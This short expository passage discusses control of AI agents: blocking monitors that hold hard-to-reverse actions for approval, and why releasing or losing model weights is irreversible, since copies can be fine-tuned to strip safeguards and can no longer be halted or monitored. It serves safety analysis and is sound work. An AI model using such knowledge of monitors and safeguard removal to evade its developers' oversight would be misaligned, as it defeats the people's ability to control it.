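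A monitor that reacts afterwards is of limited use when an action is hard to reverse. The system has to block the action until something has checked it. Each check takes time, and checking every action would make most agents very slow, so a developer has to work out in advance which actions are hard to reverse. For example, an agent might edit a draft freely but need approval to send it.

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest example of a decision a developer cannot take back. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning and share copies. The developer can no longer halt the model, restrict who uses it, replace it with an earlier version or monitor what it does. Stolen weights create the same problem. This permanence can also benefit users, since no company can take away a model they depend on.

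A safety claim about released weights therefore has to hold without further protection from the developer, for as long as copies exist and against people who can change the model. A good record on the developer's own servers only partly supports such a claim, because the model there had filters and monitors around it. Before release, the developer could test the model without them and let a red team fine-tune it. The developer would still have to allow for better fine-tuning methods in the future, and could not withdraw the model if it had allowed too little.
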